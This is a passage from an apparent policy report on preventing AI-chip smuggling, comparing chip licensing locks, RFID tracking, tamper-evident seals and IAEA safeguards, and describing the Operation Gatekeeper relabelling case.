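The comparison with Clipper is only partly fair, because Clipper was built to let the government read private communications, whereas a licence check needs no access to the user's data. But a licensing system would also have a central secret, the signing key. A thief who copied it could issue unlimited licences, much as a shoplifter with a removal tool can take off any ink tag. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the key, all the chips that depended on it would stop working permanently.

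Petrie proposes that the authority keep backups in different places, use different keys for different batches of chips and require several independent bodies to approve each licence. These measures would limit the damage from a stolen or lost key, but they would also add organisations whose failure could delay a renewal.

The bills partly address the point about hospitals. Huizenga's amendment doesn't direct the Secretary to apply the rules to chips inside the United States, or to chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres. That would leave out most processors in scanners and radar. But the risk would remain if Nvidia built the lock into every chip of a model to avoid making two versions, because American data centres would then contain the circuits too.

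Nvidia also rejects the comparison with phones, arguing that users choose and control features such as "find my phone". It likens a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. This seems to be its best argument. A phone's owner turns on the lock for protection against thieves. When chips are diverted, the owner may be the smuggler, so someone else has to control the lock and be able to use it against the owner's wishes. Honest buyers gain nothing directly from such a lock and will probably accept it only if they would otherwise get fewer chips or none. That is why Petrie and CNAS both link these mechanisms to easier exports.

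A buyer might reasonably worry that the authority would one day refuse licences for reasons unrelated to smuggling. Some supporters of licensing want it to have wider uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a "pause button" with which governments or international bodies could halt large AI projects even after the chips were in place. Petrie also mentions delaying licences broadly if an AI system turned out to have very dangerous abilities. People who fear such systems may see this power as the main attraction of licensing, but a foreign government planning its hospitals or army around American chips would see it as a threat.

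China's reaction suggests that suspicion alone can harm sales. In July 2025, when no American law required a kill switch, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia sold there. According to Xinhua (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and American experts' claims that "remote shutdown" technology for Nvidia chips was mature. Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would allow remote control, as Fortune (2025) reported.

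The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law predicts that such fears would drive other countries to Chinese suppliers. That is plausible, but how many would switch depends on the quality and supply of Chinese chips. Huizenga's amendment allows the Commerce Department, under certain conditions, to waive the rules if foreign competition makes them too burdensome.

### When the lock stops the wrong user

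Mistakes with ink tags do little harm. If a cashier forgets to remove one, the customer can bring the garment back with the receipt, and if a tag breaks in the stockroom, the shop loses one garment. The shop also benefits from the tags, so it can judge whether they are worth the occasional stained garment.

Disabling a data centre by mistake would cost its lawful user far more. Suppose a company rents out 10,000 AI chips at $3 an hour each. If a failed renewal stopped all of them, the company would lose $720,000 a day in revenue, and its customers might lose work. Stopping even a few chips could hold up many others, because a large training run divides one calculation among thousands of chips that have to wait for each other's results.

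If those chips needed weekly licences, the company would have to renew about 520,000 licences a year. At a success rate of 99.999 per cent, about five renewals would fail, which a well-run data centre could handle. The greater danger is a fault that affects every chip at once, such as a broken licence server or a firmware bug. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a lost connection or deliver new licences by satellite or by hand.

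Longer licences also help smugglers. A 30-day licence gives a lawful operator up to 30 days to fix a problem, but it also lets a diverted chip run for up to 30 days after the authority stops renewing its licence. Owners could extend that time by stockpiling licences, unless the authority issued more only to owners who proved they had used their old ones.

A lapsed licence is easier to undo than an ink stain, since a new file restores the chip. But the user still loses the days when the chip didn't work, and the government that wanted the lock would not cover that loss unless the law made it compensate the user.

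## RFID tags and stock counts

Shops use RFID (radio-frequency identification) tags mainly to find out what they have in stock. Each tag carries its own number, so a shop can tell two identical pairs of jeans apart. Four manufacturers shipped 42.7 billion tag chips in 2025, down from a record in 2024, according to the RAIN Alliance, an industry group.

### How a tag works without a battery

The usual retail tag is a flat antenna with a tiny chip attached. It is passive (battery-free) and works at ultra-high frequency (UHF), between 860 and 930 MHz under GS1's *EPC® Radio-Frequency Identity Generation-2 UHF RFID Standard* (2026). A reader transmits a radio signal, and the antenna collects enough energy from it to power the chip. The chip then varies how strongly the antenna reflects the signal, and the reader decodes these changes as ones and zeros.

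If every tag in a stockroom replied at once, the reader would receive only noise, so it announces a set of time slots and each tag picks one at random. When its slot comes up, the tag sends a short random number, the reader repeats that number, and the tag sends its item number. Tags that picked the same slot try again in a later round. Arm's *The Connected, Intelligent… Sweater* gives a top speed of 1,000 items a second, a range of up to 10 metres and a price of a few cents a tag. The range is short because a tag 10 metres away receives about a quarter of the power it would get at 5 metres, and below a certain level the chip doesn't start.

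The item number usually identifies the company, the product and the individual item. Software matches it to a stock record, which holds the item's description and the time and place of the last reading. The recorded place is the position of the RFID reader, and the software receives no new data between readings.

Metal reflects UHF signals and liquids absorb them. When Patton and Hardgrave lined an open shopping bag with a single layer of foil, their reader found 77 per cent of the fifty tags inside, compared with about 95 per cent in an ordinary bag. They were also able to make a foil bag with fewer items in it that hid its contents from the RFID reader and both kinds of alarm gate. Tags held close to a person's body were also harder to read, probably because water in the body absorbed the signal.

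A closed steel server case blocks radio waves much better than an open foil bag. At 915 MHz the wavelength is about 33 centimetres, and radio waves hardly get through openings much smaller than their wavelength. Ventilation holes are usually a few millimetres across, so a reader in the aisle would probably miss a tag stuck to an AI chip inside. Impinj, which makes tag chips, says its newer ones read well on goods containing metal, but that helps mainly with tags on the outside. An outside tag identifies the case, and someone could remove the eight AI chips and leave the tag in place.

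### What better counts were worth to shops

Stock records go wrong even when nothing is missing. If a customer buys three of one product and three of another, and the cashier scans the first product six times, both records will be wrong. Hardgrave, Miles and Mitchell (2009), in *Item-Level RFID for Apparel*, studied such errors at Bloomingdale's, an American department store chain, as part of the University of Arkansas's RFID research. A professional stock-counting firm counted the men's and women's jeans in two stores, one with RFID and one without, two or three times a week for 13 weeks.

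The clearest result was the time saved. Counting about 10,000 items took two hours with a handheld RFID reader and 53 hours with a barcode scanner, which has to see each label. The effect on accuracy is less certain. Nobody corrected the store's real records during the trial, and the share of product lines whose record exactly matched the count fell slightly in both stores. When the researchers simulated correcting the records with the RFID counts, accuracy rose by 27 per cent. They withheld the actual accuracy levels as confidential, so it is unclear how close to correct the simulated records became.

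Beck interviewed ten retailers, most of them clothing companies, for *Measuring the Impact of RFID in Retailing* (2018), a report for the industry group ECR. With RFID, their stock accuracy typically rose from 65–75 per cent to 93–99 per cent. Sales generally rose by 1.5 to 5.5 per cent at the seven retailers that shared sales data, because a shop that knows it has run out of something can reorder it.

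Beck advised treating the results with "a fair degree of caution", since he could not verify them and the companies measured them differently. All ten had decided to keep RFID, so the study offers little evidence about retailers that tried it and gave up. GS1, which maintains the tag standard, helped pay for the work. Still, the improvement in accuracy is large and easy to explain, as staff who can count stock in hours will count it more often. ECR Retail Loss' *Utilising RFID in Retailing*, a later survey of 25 companies, found that counting stock with handheld readers was still the main use.

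Accurate stock records seem to raise sales however a shop obtains them. RGIS's *ECR Inventory Accuracy Research Study* describes work with seven European retailers in which about 60 per cent of stock records were wrong. Correcting them raised sales by 4 to 8 per cent. That error rate is much higher than Beck's companies reported before they adopted RFID. The difference may come from the goods or from how strictly each study defined an accurate record.

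### Missing goods and stolen goods

Frequent counts reveal a loss sooner, while staff may still be able to find out how it happened. Most of the companies in Beck's study collected RFID data every one to three weeks, whereas a retailer that counts once a year may not discover a loss for months. Even a weekly count, however, shows only that an item is missing.

An RFID reader at the exit can also record which item left, when, and by which door. At Bloomingdale's, cashiers took the tags off at the till, so a tag detected at a door meant either a theft or a cashier's mistake. The researchers looked for a sale of the same product and, if they found none, classed the reading as a theft. They identified several thefts in a few weeks, and in two cases the thief did not get away. The method could miss some thefts, since a stolen pair of jeans would look like a cashier's mistake if another customer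 had bought the same product.

There is little evidence that RFID reduces theft. None of the eight trials that Sidebottom and colleagues reviewed tested RFID. Only one of Beck's ten retailers reported a figure, a 15 per cent fall in shrinkage. The retailer credited this partly to fewer stock errors and partly to guards deterring some thieves with handheld devices that showed a picture of any unpaid item leaving the store. Companies that tried to read tags at exits detected 70 to 80 per cent of them, and the rate was sometimes as low as 60 per cent in thefts staged during store visits.

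The tags were also card labels and stickers, which a thief could easily pull off. Two of the retailers avoided presenting them as security devices, because that would encourage thieves to remove them and so spoil the stock count. A chip exporter would face the same conflict, since buyers have some reason to keep a tag that helps them manage their own equipment, but a smuggler will remove one that helps an export agency.

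More recent projects use exit readings as evidence after a theft. RFID Journal's *Crime Evidence Leverages RFID for Loss Prevention* (2024) describes a Sensormatic system that links each reading to video from the door. If someone steals an armful of clothes, the shop can give police a list of the items and their total value. The total can determine whether the theft is a felony, which American police often investigate more intensively than a misdemeanour. The article relies on Sensormatic's president and gives no count of arrests or convictions. *Re-examining NRF PROTECT 2025 through the lens of RFID*, published by the tag maker Avery Dennison, argues that item numbers also help with major investigations. In principle, an investigator who finds tagged goods in a reseller's warehouse could trace them to a shop that never sold them.

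In 2026, RFID Journal's *From Alarms to Insights* argued that RFID readings at store exits show which products disappear most and at what times of day. Macy's has "smart exits" that record when and where stolen goods leave. But Shop! Association's *Macy's Ramps Up RFID Use to Combat Crime* acknowledges that RFID might not have stopped the mass thefts that other chains had suffered. RGIS's *Amplifying Risk in the Retail Environment* judges that independent evidence on RFID still lags behind commercial claims.

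An exit reader, like an alarm gate, can't track goods beyond the door, although video might show police a car's number plate. A reader at a data centre's loading bay could record that a server left at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, but not whether it went to a repair shop or to China.

### Why ordinary tags are easy to copy

*Shoehorning Security into the EPC Standard* (Bailey and Juels, 2006) describes common RFID tags as "license plate" tags with almost none of the cryptography that other devices use to prove their identity. Each tag transmits a fixed number to anyone nearby with the right equipment. A forger can read the number and write it into a blank tag, and software that checks only the number will accept the copy. Many tags also contain an identifier written at the factory, which can expose a copy made on an ordinary blank. But a more skilled forger can build a device that imitates a tag and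 sends any identifier the forger chooses.

GS1 added a defence in the second version of its standard, in October 2013. The reader sends the tag a random number, the tag encrypts it with a secret key, and the reader checks the result. A recorded reply won't work later because the reader sends a different number each time. NID Solutions' *EPC Gen2v2 optional commands for electronic article surveillance* explains that the key can be 128 bits long, which gives too many possible keys for anyone to try them all. A forger would have to extract the key from the tag or steal it from whoever keeps the list of keys.

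These commands are optional, so a tag can meet the standard without any way to prove that it is genuine. When GS1 approved them, it expected interest from the aerospace, defence, luxury goods and pharmaceutical industries, according to RFID Journal's *GS1 Ratifies EPC Gen2v2, Adds Security Features, More Memory*. It is hard to establish how many adopted them, and the RAIN Alliance's shipment figures don't count such tags separately. Most shops have little reason to pay for them, since a forged tag on a jumper gains a thief very little. GS1's *Gen2v3 Fact Sheet* (2024) promotes the third version of the standard mainly for faster and more accurate reading.

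An exporter of AI servers could afford the better tags. One smuggler's order implied a price of $50,000 a chip. At that price, a server with eight AI chips costs $400,000, so even a $20 tag would add only 0.005 per cent. But the cryptography proves only that the tag is genuine. A smuggler can peel the tag off and leave it in Malaysia, where it will pass every check while the server runs in China. Preventing this would require a key inside the AI chip itself.

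### One pallet of AI servers

Suppose a factory in Taiwan packs four AI servers, containing 32 AI chips in total, on a pallet for a data centre in Malaysia. Workers put a tag made for metal surfaces on the outside of each server's case, where a reader can detect it through the cardboard, and another tag on the pallet. Software links the four server numbers to the pallet number. Hardgrave and colleagues call this arrangement nested visibility. As long as nobody has unpacked the pallet, one reading of its tag can replace four readings of the server tags.

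| Where the pallet is | Whose reader sees the tags | What the record gains |
|---|---|---|
| Factory packing area | Server maker | Four server numbers, linked to one pallet |
| Factory loading door | Server maker | Time of departure |
| Air freight warehouse | Freight company | Times of arrival and departure |
| Distributor's warehouse in Malaysia | Distributor | Arrival, and the end of the pallet link when staff unpack it |
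| Data centre loading bay | Buyer | Arrival of each server |
| Data centre, at each stock count | Buyer | Presence of each tag on that date |
| Anywhere, after the buyer's last count | Nobody | Nothing |

Readers will miss some tags even when companies are honest. If a reader detects 95 per cent of tags, as in the shopping bag test, it will detect all four servers on a pallet only 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴), so nearly one complete pallet in five would seem to be short. The detection rate for servers could be higher or lower, but a worker can usually settle the matter by scanning the pallet again with a handheld reader. A missing reading is therefore a reason to check the pallet, but only weak evidence that a server is gone.

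RFID records are most useful during shipping. If the freight company scans four servers on departure and the distributor finds only three, even after a second scan, the loss probably happened between those two readings, which leaves only a few people to question. This works only if both companies send their readings to a shared system. They have good commercial reasons to do so, because neither wants to pay for a server that the other lost.

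After delivery, every reading comes from the buyer's equipment. Suppose the buyer counts four servers in Malaysia each month through June, then sells them in July after a crew removes the tags. The exporter's record will still show four servers in Malaysia, last seen in June. Shops have a similar problem, which Hardgrave and colleagues call frozen inventory. When thieves take the last of a product, the inventory system still lists some in stock and orders no more. Customers can't buy the missing items, so no sale corrects the record, and it stays wrong until somebody counts the shelf.

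RFID tags can be read from 10 metres away at best, and metal racks and walls obstruct the signal, so nobody can count the servers from outside the building. The RAIN Alliance expects ordinary smartphones to include tag readers before long. An inspector would then not have to carry special equipment, but would still need the buyer's permission to enter.

### What a chip seller could rely on

RFID could give companies that want accurate records a shared record of each server's movements, at little cost. Evidence from shops supports this fairly well. Refrigerated & Frozen Foods' *Line item RFID to increase supply chain efficiency* describes a study by GS1's American branch and Auburn University's RFID laboratory, which covered more than a million items moving between brands and retailers. Without RFID, 69 per cent of orders contained data errors, while companies that used it could achieve 99.9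 per cent accuracy. *RFID Lab's legacy of innovation* (Weaver and Smart, 2025) reports that the laboratory moved to Auburn from Arkansas more than a decade ago, so this study is less independent of the Bloomingdale's one than it may appear.

Fewer honest errors would also make dishonest ones easier to notice, because a missing server stands out less when most shipments arrive with some mistake in the paperwork. The readings could help a prosecutor show that a server reached a company that denies having received it.

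None of this gives an exporter control over a buyer who has stopped cooperating. A contract could require monthly scans and allow a visit whenever the buyer missed one, which would expose a buyer who had stopped counting. But a buyer who had sold the servers could keep the four tags in a drawer and scan them every month, so the exporter would receive a perfect stock count and have no reason to visit.

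## Tamper-evident seals in laboratory tests and nuclear inspection

A buyer can take RFID tags off servers, keep them in a drawer and go on scanning them, because nothing shows that the tags were removed. A tamper-evident seal could reveal the removal. For example, a wire can run through the door handles of a server rack, with a small numbered seal joining its ends. Nobody can then open the door without cutting the wire or opening the seal. If an inspector later finds both intact, with the right number on the seal, the rack probably holds what it held when it was sealed.

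### How a seal differs from a lock or a tag

A seal only has to leave evidence that someone got in, not delay them as a lock does, so even a strip of paper can be a good seal. The foil under the cap of a medicine bottle works this way. Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, objects to the term "tamper-proof", partly because a seal that nobody could tamper with could never leave evidence of tampering.

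According to Johnston and Warner's *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, an intruder defeats a seal by opening it and then resealing the container, with the original or a counterfeit, without anyone noticing. Tearing off the seal doesn't defeat it, because the next inspector will see that it is gone.

A tag identifies an object. Johnston and Warner distinguish inventory tags, which people use where nobody is trying to cheat, from security tags, which have to withstand counterfeiting and "lifting". Lifting means moving a tag to another object undetected, as smugglers do when they move a serial-number sticker between servers. A seal also needs a unique identifier, since an intruder could otherwise replace a broken seal with a new one of the same type. A seal is reliable evidence about an AI server only if it is hard to copy and lift, and the person checking it knows what an intact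 one looks like. Johnston considers barcodes and RFID labels generally too easy to copy or lift to be much use for detecting tampering.

### How the seals did in the laboratory

Roger Johnston led a team that assessed seals for government agencies and companies, first at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne National Laboratory. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia, 1996) reported that the team had defeated all 94 seal designs it studied, most of them in wide use. The average defeat took 4.3 minutes, the fastest 3 seconds and the slowest about two hours. Tools, materials and services cost $56 on average, and one person could carry everything needed.

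The team later extended the work to 244 designs, with results that were no better for the seals.

| Result for 244 seal designs | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of defeating another seal of the same type | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to work out a successful method | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of seals took much more time or money. Over half of the designs were used for critical purposes. About 19 per cent, or 46 designs, were used in nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether governments are diverting nuclear material to weapons.

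Price was a poor guide to a seal's security, even though the most expensive seal cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. In the 1996 study, the correlation between a seal's price and the time needed to defeat it was only 0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Each extra dollar added less than a second to that time on average. In the larger study, the correlation was 0.10, and advanced technology helped only slightly more than a high price. An exporter therefore can't assume that a $100 seal will protect a $400,000 server better than a $1 seal.

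Johnston's main conclusion is that a seal is no better than the procedures for using it. These cover how an organisation buys, stores, fits, inspects and disposes of its seals, how it protects its records of seal numbers, and how it trains staff. Most of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, but these work only if the people who fit and inspect seals know the weaknesses and have practised looking for signs of an attack. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco found in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (2002) that users almost never adopted such changes.

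Experience alone doesn't seem to be enough to detect tampering. At a 2006 symposium on seals, 71 specialists in tamper detection tried to identify packages that a student on Johnston's team had tampered with using simple methods. Statistically, they did no better than guessing. The packages were consumer goods, however, and an inspector with a reference photograph of a particular seal should have a better chance.

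The laboratory times measure a successful attempt by a well-practised person and exclude the practice, so they don't give the odds that a real intruder would succeed. Johnston's team included physicists, mechanics, an artist and a former car-body repairer. The team sometimes studied a seal without considering how a particular user would inspect it, and that inspection might have exposed some of the attacks. The 244 designs are also a small part of the 5,000 or more on sale.

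An ordinary warehouse thief might be much worse at defeating seals than these experts, but a network that smuggles AI servers could afford to hire people with similar skills and could practise on seals of the same type before attempting the real one. The results are therefore more worrying for chip exporters than for most users of seals.

### Voting machines in New Jersey

Seals on New Jersey's voting machines were of little use because officials had no working routine for checking them. Andrew Appel, a Princeton computer scientist, examined the machines as an expert witness in a lawsuit and described what he found in *Security Seals on Voting Machines* (2011). Poll workers were supposed to write the number of one seal in the official report for each polling place, but they left it out of about half the reports that Appel's colleague obtained. Without that number, nobody could have known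 whether the seal was the original or a replacement.

The cover over the vote-counting circuit board had a place for a seal, but the seal was missing when Appel examined the machine. He thought a technician had probably removed it to change the batteries and nobody had replaced it. The state responded to the lawsuit by adding more seals, and Appel worked out how to defeat those too. He concluded that New Jersey's procedures for using seals had not been effective at all.

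### The nuclear inspectors' seal

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, has a much stronger inspection routine. Its inspectors measure the nuclear material in a container and then seal the container. If they find the seal intact on a later visit, they have good reason to believe that nobody has touched the contents, and they usually don't have to repeat all the measurements.

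The IAEA's traditional seal is a small copper and brass capsule. Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013) dates its use to 1966 and describes it as a modified US Internal Revenue Service seal. An inspector threads a wire through the container's closure, secures the ends inside the capsule and snaps on a cap. Unique markings on the inside surfaces identify the seal, and the IAEA records them beforehand. At the next visit, the inspector examines the wire, cuts it, fits a new seal and takes the old one back to headquarters in Vienna, where staff check the markings.

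In 2020, IAEA's *Safeguarding the Future* reported that inspectors distributed and verified more than 15,000 of these seals a year. The headquarters check is thorough but slow. By the time it reveals a counterfeit, the inspector has long since left the site and whoever switched the seal has had time to hide the evidence.

The replacement is made of aluminium and polycarbonate and needs no battery. Its parts are etched with unique patterns, which the inspector compares with reference photographs using a handheld reader. The inspector gets the result on the spot and can start asking questions before leaving. The reader also records who fitted and checked the seal, when and where, which the IAEA previously did by hand. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the new seal was still gradually replacing the old one in mid-2025.

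The IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It had verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. In 2023 the safeguards department had 848 staff, a regular budget of €162 million and €28 million in extra contributions, by the IAEA's figures. In 2022 about 275 of its staff were inspectors who regularly went to sites.

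### Why seals work for the IAEA

IAEA inspectors have a legal right to return and inspect because governments sign safeguards agreements with the agency. In mid-2025, 191 states had such agreements in force. Of those, 144 also had an additional protocol in force, which gives inspectors access to more places at 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours' notice.

The number of sites is also manageable. In 2024 the IAEA had 1,388 facilities and other locations under safeguards, and its staff spent 14,777 days in the field, an average of almost 11 days per site, although inspectors concentrate on the most sensitive ones.

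The IAEA's main method is accounting, and seals supplement it. Each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors compare the declarations with their own measurements. Sandia National Laboratories describes the purpose of seals and cameras as "continuity of knowledge", or assurance that nothing has changed between inspections. A seal on a container of unknown contents would be almost worthless, because inspectors would learn only that the contents had not changed.

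Cameras help cover what seals miss. They take pictures at intervals shorter than the minimum time needed to remove the material, and they work best in storerooms where people have little reason to move anything. Brazil and Argentina's joint nuclear inspection agency uses them because its inspectors may need up to two hours after announcing themselves to reach the part of a plant they want to see. A camera taking frequent pictures covers that period.

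Even a seal that works is of little use if inspectors can't reach it, as has happened in Iran. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. A year later the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said that if inspectors returned, they would first try to find out whether the agency's seals were intact and whether any material was missing, as Kelly (2026) reported in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*. The IAEA estimated that Iran had held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent before the conflict, and it didn't know how much of this had survived. In November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

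Equipment that sends data remotely can reduce this dependence, at least where the government cooperates. In Ukraine, where the war has made some nuclear sites hard to reach, the IAEA says remote data collection, cameras and electronic seals have helped preserve its knowledge of the material there.

### Why AI servers are harder to seal

A government copying the IAEA's system for AI chips would need many more seals. The 136,000 chips that Megaspeed reportedly imported would fill 17,000 eight-chip servers. Checking one seal per server once a year would take 17,000 checks, about 70 per cent of the IAEA's worldwide total in 2025. BIS's enforcement budget is also far smaller than the IAEA's safeguards budget, and export officers have many other duties.

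Sealing whole racks would reduce the number of seals needed. Nvidia sells racks that hold 72 AI chips, so 136,000 chips would fit into about 1,900 racks. The number of sites need not be a problem for the largest buyers either, because they put tens of thousands of chips in one place. Small resellers would be harder to keep up with, because they may hold a few servers for a few weeks.

Maintenance is probably a bigger obstacle than numbers. A sealed cask of nuclear material can stand untouched for years, but technicians need access to AI servers to replace chips, cables and cooling parts. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that a training run on about 16,000 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day, and attributed most of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Technicians can fix some of these faults without opening anything, but others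 require a new part.

Repairs would reduce the saving from sealing racks. Suppose a rack has 18 removable trays of chips and each tray needs a repair once every two years. Technicians would have to break the rack's seal nine times a year. After each repair, an inspector would find a new seal, which wouldn't show whether the technician had replaced a faulty chip or removed a good one to sell. If the inspector then had to count the chips again, the seal would have saved no work.

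Somebody also has to put on a new seal after each repair. The IAEA fits its own seals, but no exporter could send an employee to Malaysia for every failed cable. If the buyer's technicians held a supply of seals, they could open a rack whenever they liked and reseal it. The exporter could number each seal and require a photograph of every repair, which would help to catch careless record-keeping but wouldn't stop a dishonest buyer from inventing a repair.

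The container is another weak point. A seal on the door is useless if someone can take off the back panel, and Sandia National Laboratories considers the container as important as the seal. It asks about nuclear storage, "How do you verify a container you don't own?" The IAEA faces this problem because plant operators choose their own casks. Server racks would be harder to verify because they need openings for air, power and network cables.

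No treaty gives American officials a right to inspect AI chips in other countries. An exporter can write visits into a sales contract, and BIS can make them a condition of a licence, but a buyer who has already sold the chips may not care about losing future supplies. The host government may also object to American inspectors in a data centre that holds its citizens' data. Whoever fitted the seals is unlikely to be able to inspect them once the chips are in China.

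When a buyer admits inspectors, seals could answer part of Rehman's objection to announced visits. If the buyer opened a sealed rack in March, advance notice of a June inspection wouldn't help them hide the broken seal. This advantage disappears if the buyer can defeat the seal, and Johnston's results suggest that a determined buyer often could.

### Where seals could still fit

Shipping is the easiest case. The server maker could seal a crate in Taiwan, send a photograph and the seal's number to the data centre separately, and have staff there check both on arrival. Nobody normally needs to open the crate on the way, and customs officers who did could record the old number and fit a new seal. If the parties at both ends are honest, they would learn about tampering by a freight worker or a thief. The method would not catch a buyer who receives the crate, breaks the seal lawfully and sends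 the servers to China.

Spare chips in storage resemble nuclear material more closely than working servers do. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 AI chips keeps 200 spares in 25 boxes of eight. An inspector counts the spares once and seals the boxes, and on the next visit can check the 25 seals and open only the boxes whose seals are broken or doubtful, instead of examining all 200 chips. If the data centre has used 16 spares, two boxes should be open and 16 faulty chips should be available for inspection. As with the IAEA's seals, these save time because the contents were accurately counted first and nobody needs daily access to them.

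A storeroom might be easier to protect than the boxes inside it. By the end of 2024, the IAEA had installed laser systems at five nuclear facilities in four countries to detect when someone enters a storage area. It considers them an efficient alternative to sealing each cask. A data centre could use a similar system for a locked room of spare or retired chips, or of chips that an owner had agreed not to use. The system would not work in a busy server hall, where every technician would trigger it.

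An electronic seal would suit working racks better than a wire that someone has to cut. The IAEA has used reusable electronic seals where plant staff need regular access. A light signal runs through a loop of optical fibre, and the seal records when someone opens and closes the loop. An exporter could compare this log with the data centre's repair records. For example, a six-hour opening at night with no fault on record would justify a visit. The log wouldn't show which parts someone added or removed.

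Johnston and Warner proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which store a secret as proof that nobody has opened the container and erase it at the first opening. An ordinary seal has to preserve a sign of tampering until someone inspects it, which gives an intruder time to hide the sign. With an anti-evidence seal, the intruder has nothing to hide and can't restore the secret without knowing it. A version for remote monitoring occasionally sends an "all OK" code that outsiders can't predict, and a missing code indicates a problem. One prototype needed about $6 of parts.

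They also listed the drawbacks, which include battery life, false alarms, protecting the secrets and a lack of user interest. A rack could supply power more easily than a cargo container can. But a report that a rack is still closed doesn't reveal which country it is in, and an exporter would have to decide what to do when a seal on the other side of the world stops reporting. Johnston and Warner remark that anyone who can't respond immediately doesn't need a real-time alarm. For most exporters, a record that an inspector can read at the next visit would be enough.

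*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie and three colleagues, proposes a secure enclosure that holds both the AI chip and a separate processor that monitors how the owner uses the chip. Technicians could replace the whole unit without opening the enclosure, which would avoid much of the trouble with sealed racks. But the owner would have years alone with the enclosure, so it would have to withstand far more tampering than the seals in Johnston's tests did. Manufacturers would also have to design it into new products.

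## Swapped labels, staged servers and hidden trackers in chip smuggling cases

Court papers from American smuggling cases are the best evidence so far of how well labels and inspections protect AI chips. Many of their claims are still allegations, since prosecutors write an indictment before a jury hears the defence. A guilty plea is firmer evidence, but mainly of what the person who made it did.

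### Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that Operation Gatekeeper had broken up a smuggling network. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had already pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified the shipping papers and received more than $50 million from China to help fund the scheme. According to court documents described in CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*, there were more than 7,000 chips, which works out to about $23,000 each.

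Hsu acted as a straw buyer, someone who buys goods in their own name for a customer the seller would have to refuse. The Wire China reconstructed the purchases from court documents. In October 2024 Hao Global paid the computer maker Lenovo $10.8 million for 60 baseboards, which are circuit boards that each connect up to eight AI chips. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong.

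Lenovo delivered genuine products to the customer named on the order, so nobody needed to tamper with a label to get those boards out of its warehouse. The customer lied about what it would do with them. Lenovo says it made a standard domestic sale to a buyer who falsified identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. The court documents don't indicate that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

Hsu next ordered 300 baseboards carrying 2,400 chips for $55.6 million. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the user, but the money came from Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong. BIS agents stopped a shipment in Atlanta in February 2025. CyberScoop reports that its shipping information was wrong, so the paperwork gave investigators a lead that the goods themselves might not have.

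In the best-known part of the case, which is still unproven, prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong, who owned a New York technology company, had warehouse workers remove or cover Nvidia's labels and barcodes and put on labels for SANDKYAN, a brand that does not exist. Gong allegedly gave instructions in a group chat with 20 to 30 members, and one worker told investigators that the pay was in cash. Investigators found five relabeled shipments. The export papers described the goods as "adapters", and the shipments went to Canada and probably continued to China.

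The false brand only had to match the false paperwork. A customs officer who opened a box of "adapters" and saw Nvidia's name would have had reason to ask questions, but an unfamiliar name on a circuit board is not unusual. The relabeling left the chips unchanged and cost little more than the stickers and a few hours' wages.

The relabeling scheme failed because someone told investigators what was in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent watched workers changing labels there on 12 May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*.

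The smugglers apparently believed that thieves had taken the chips. According to The Wire China, a person connected with Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million for their return if a team could inspect them first. Prosecutors allege that Benlin Yuan, who headed the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, organized the team and agreed to direct its members not to say the goods were bound for China. On 27 May, while agents watched on surveillance cameras, the team opened the SANDKYAN boxes in a BIS warehouse and compared the contents with photographs of boards bearing Nvidia labels. An associate then wired the $1 million to an account the government controlled. When three lorries came for the chips the next day, agents detained the goods.

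The team sensibly checked the boards against photographs because its members knew that the name on the box was false. A customs officer with a stack of boxes declared as "adapters" has no photographs and much less reason to open any of them.

Accounts differ on how closely Hsu's purchases were tied to the warehouses. The Wire China presents the warehouses as Hsu's new route after the Atlanta seizure, but Covering Katy describes the charges against Gong and Yuan as involving separate schemes. The Department of Justice alleges that both men "independently conspired" with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company. At least two of the relabelled consignments came from a different vendor, in Massachusetts.

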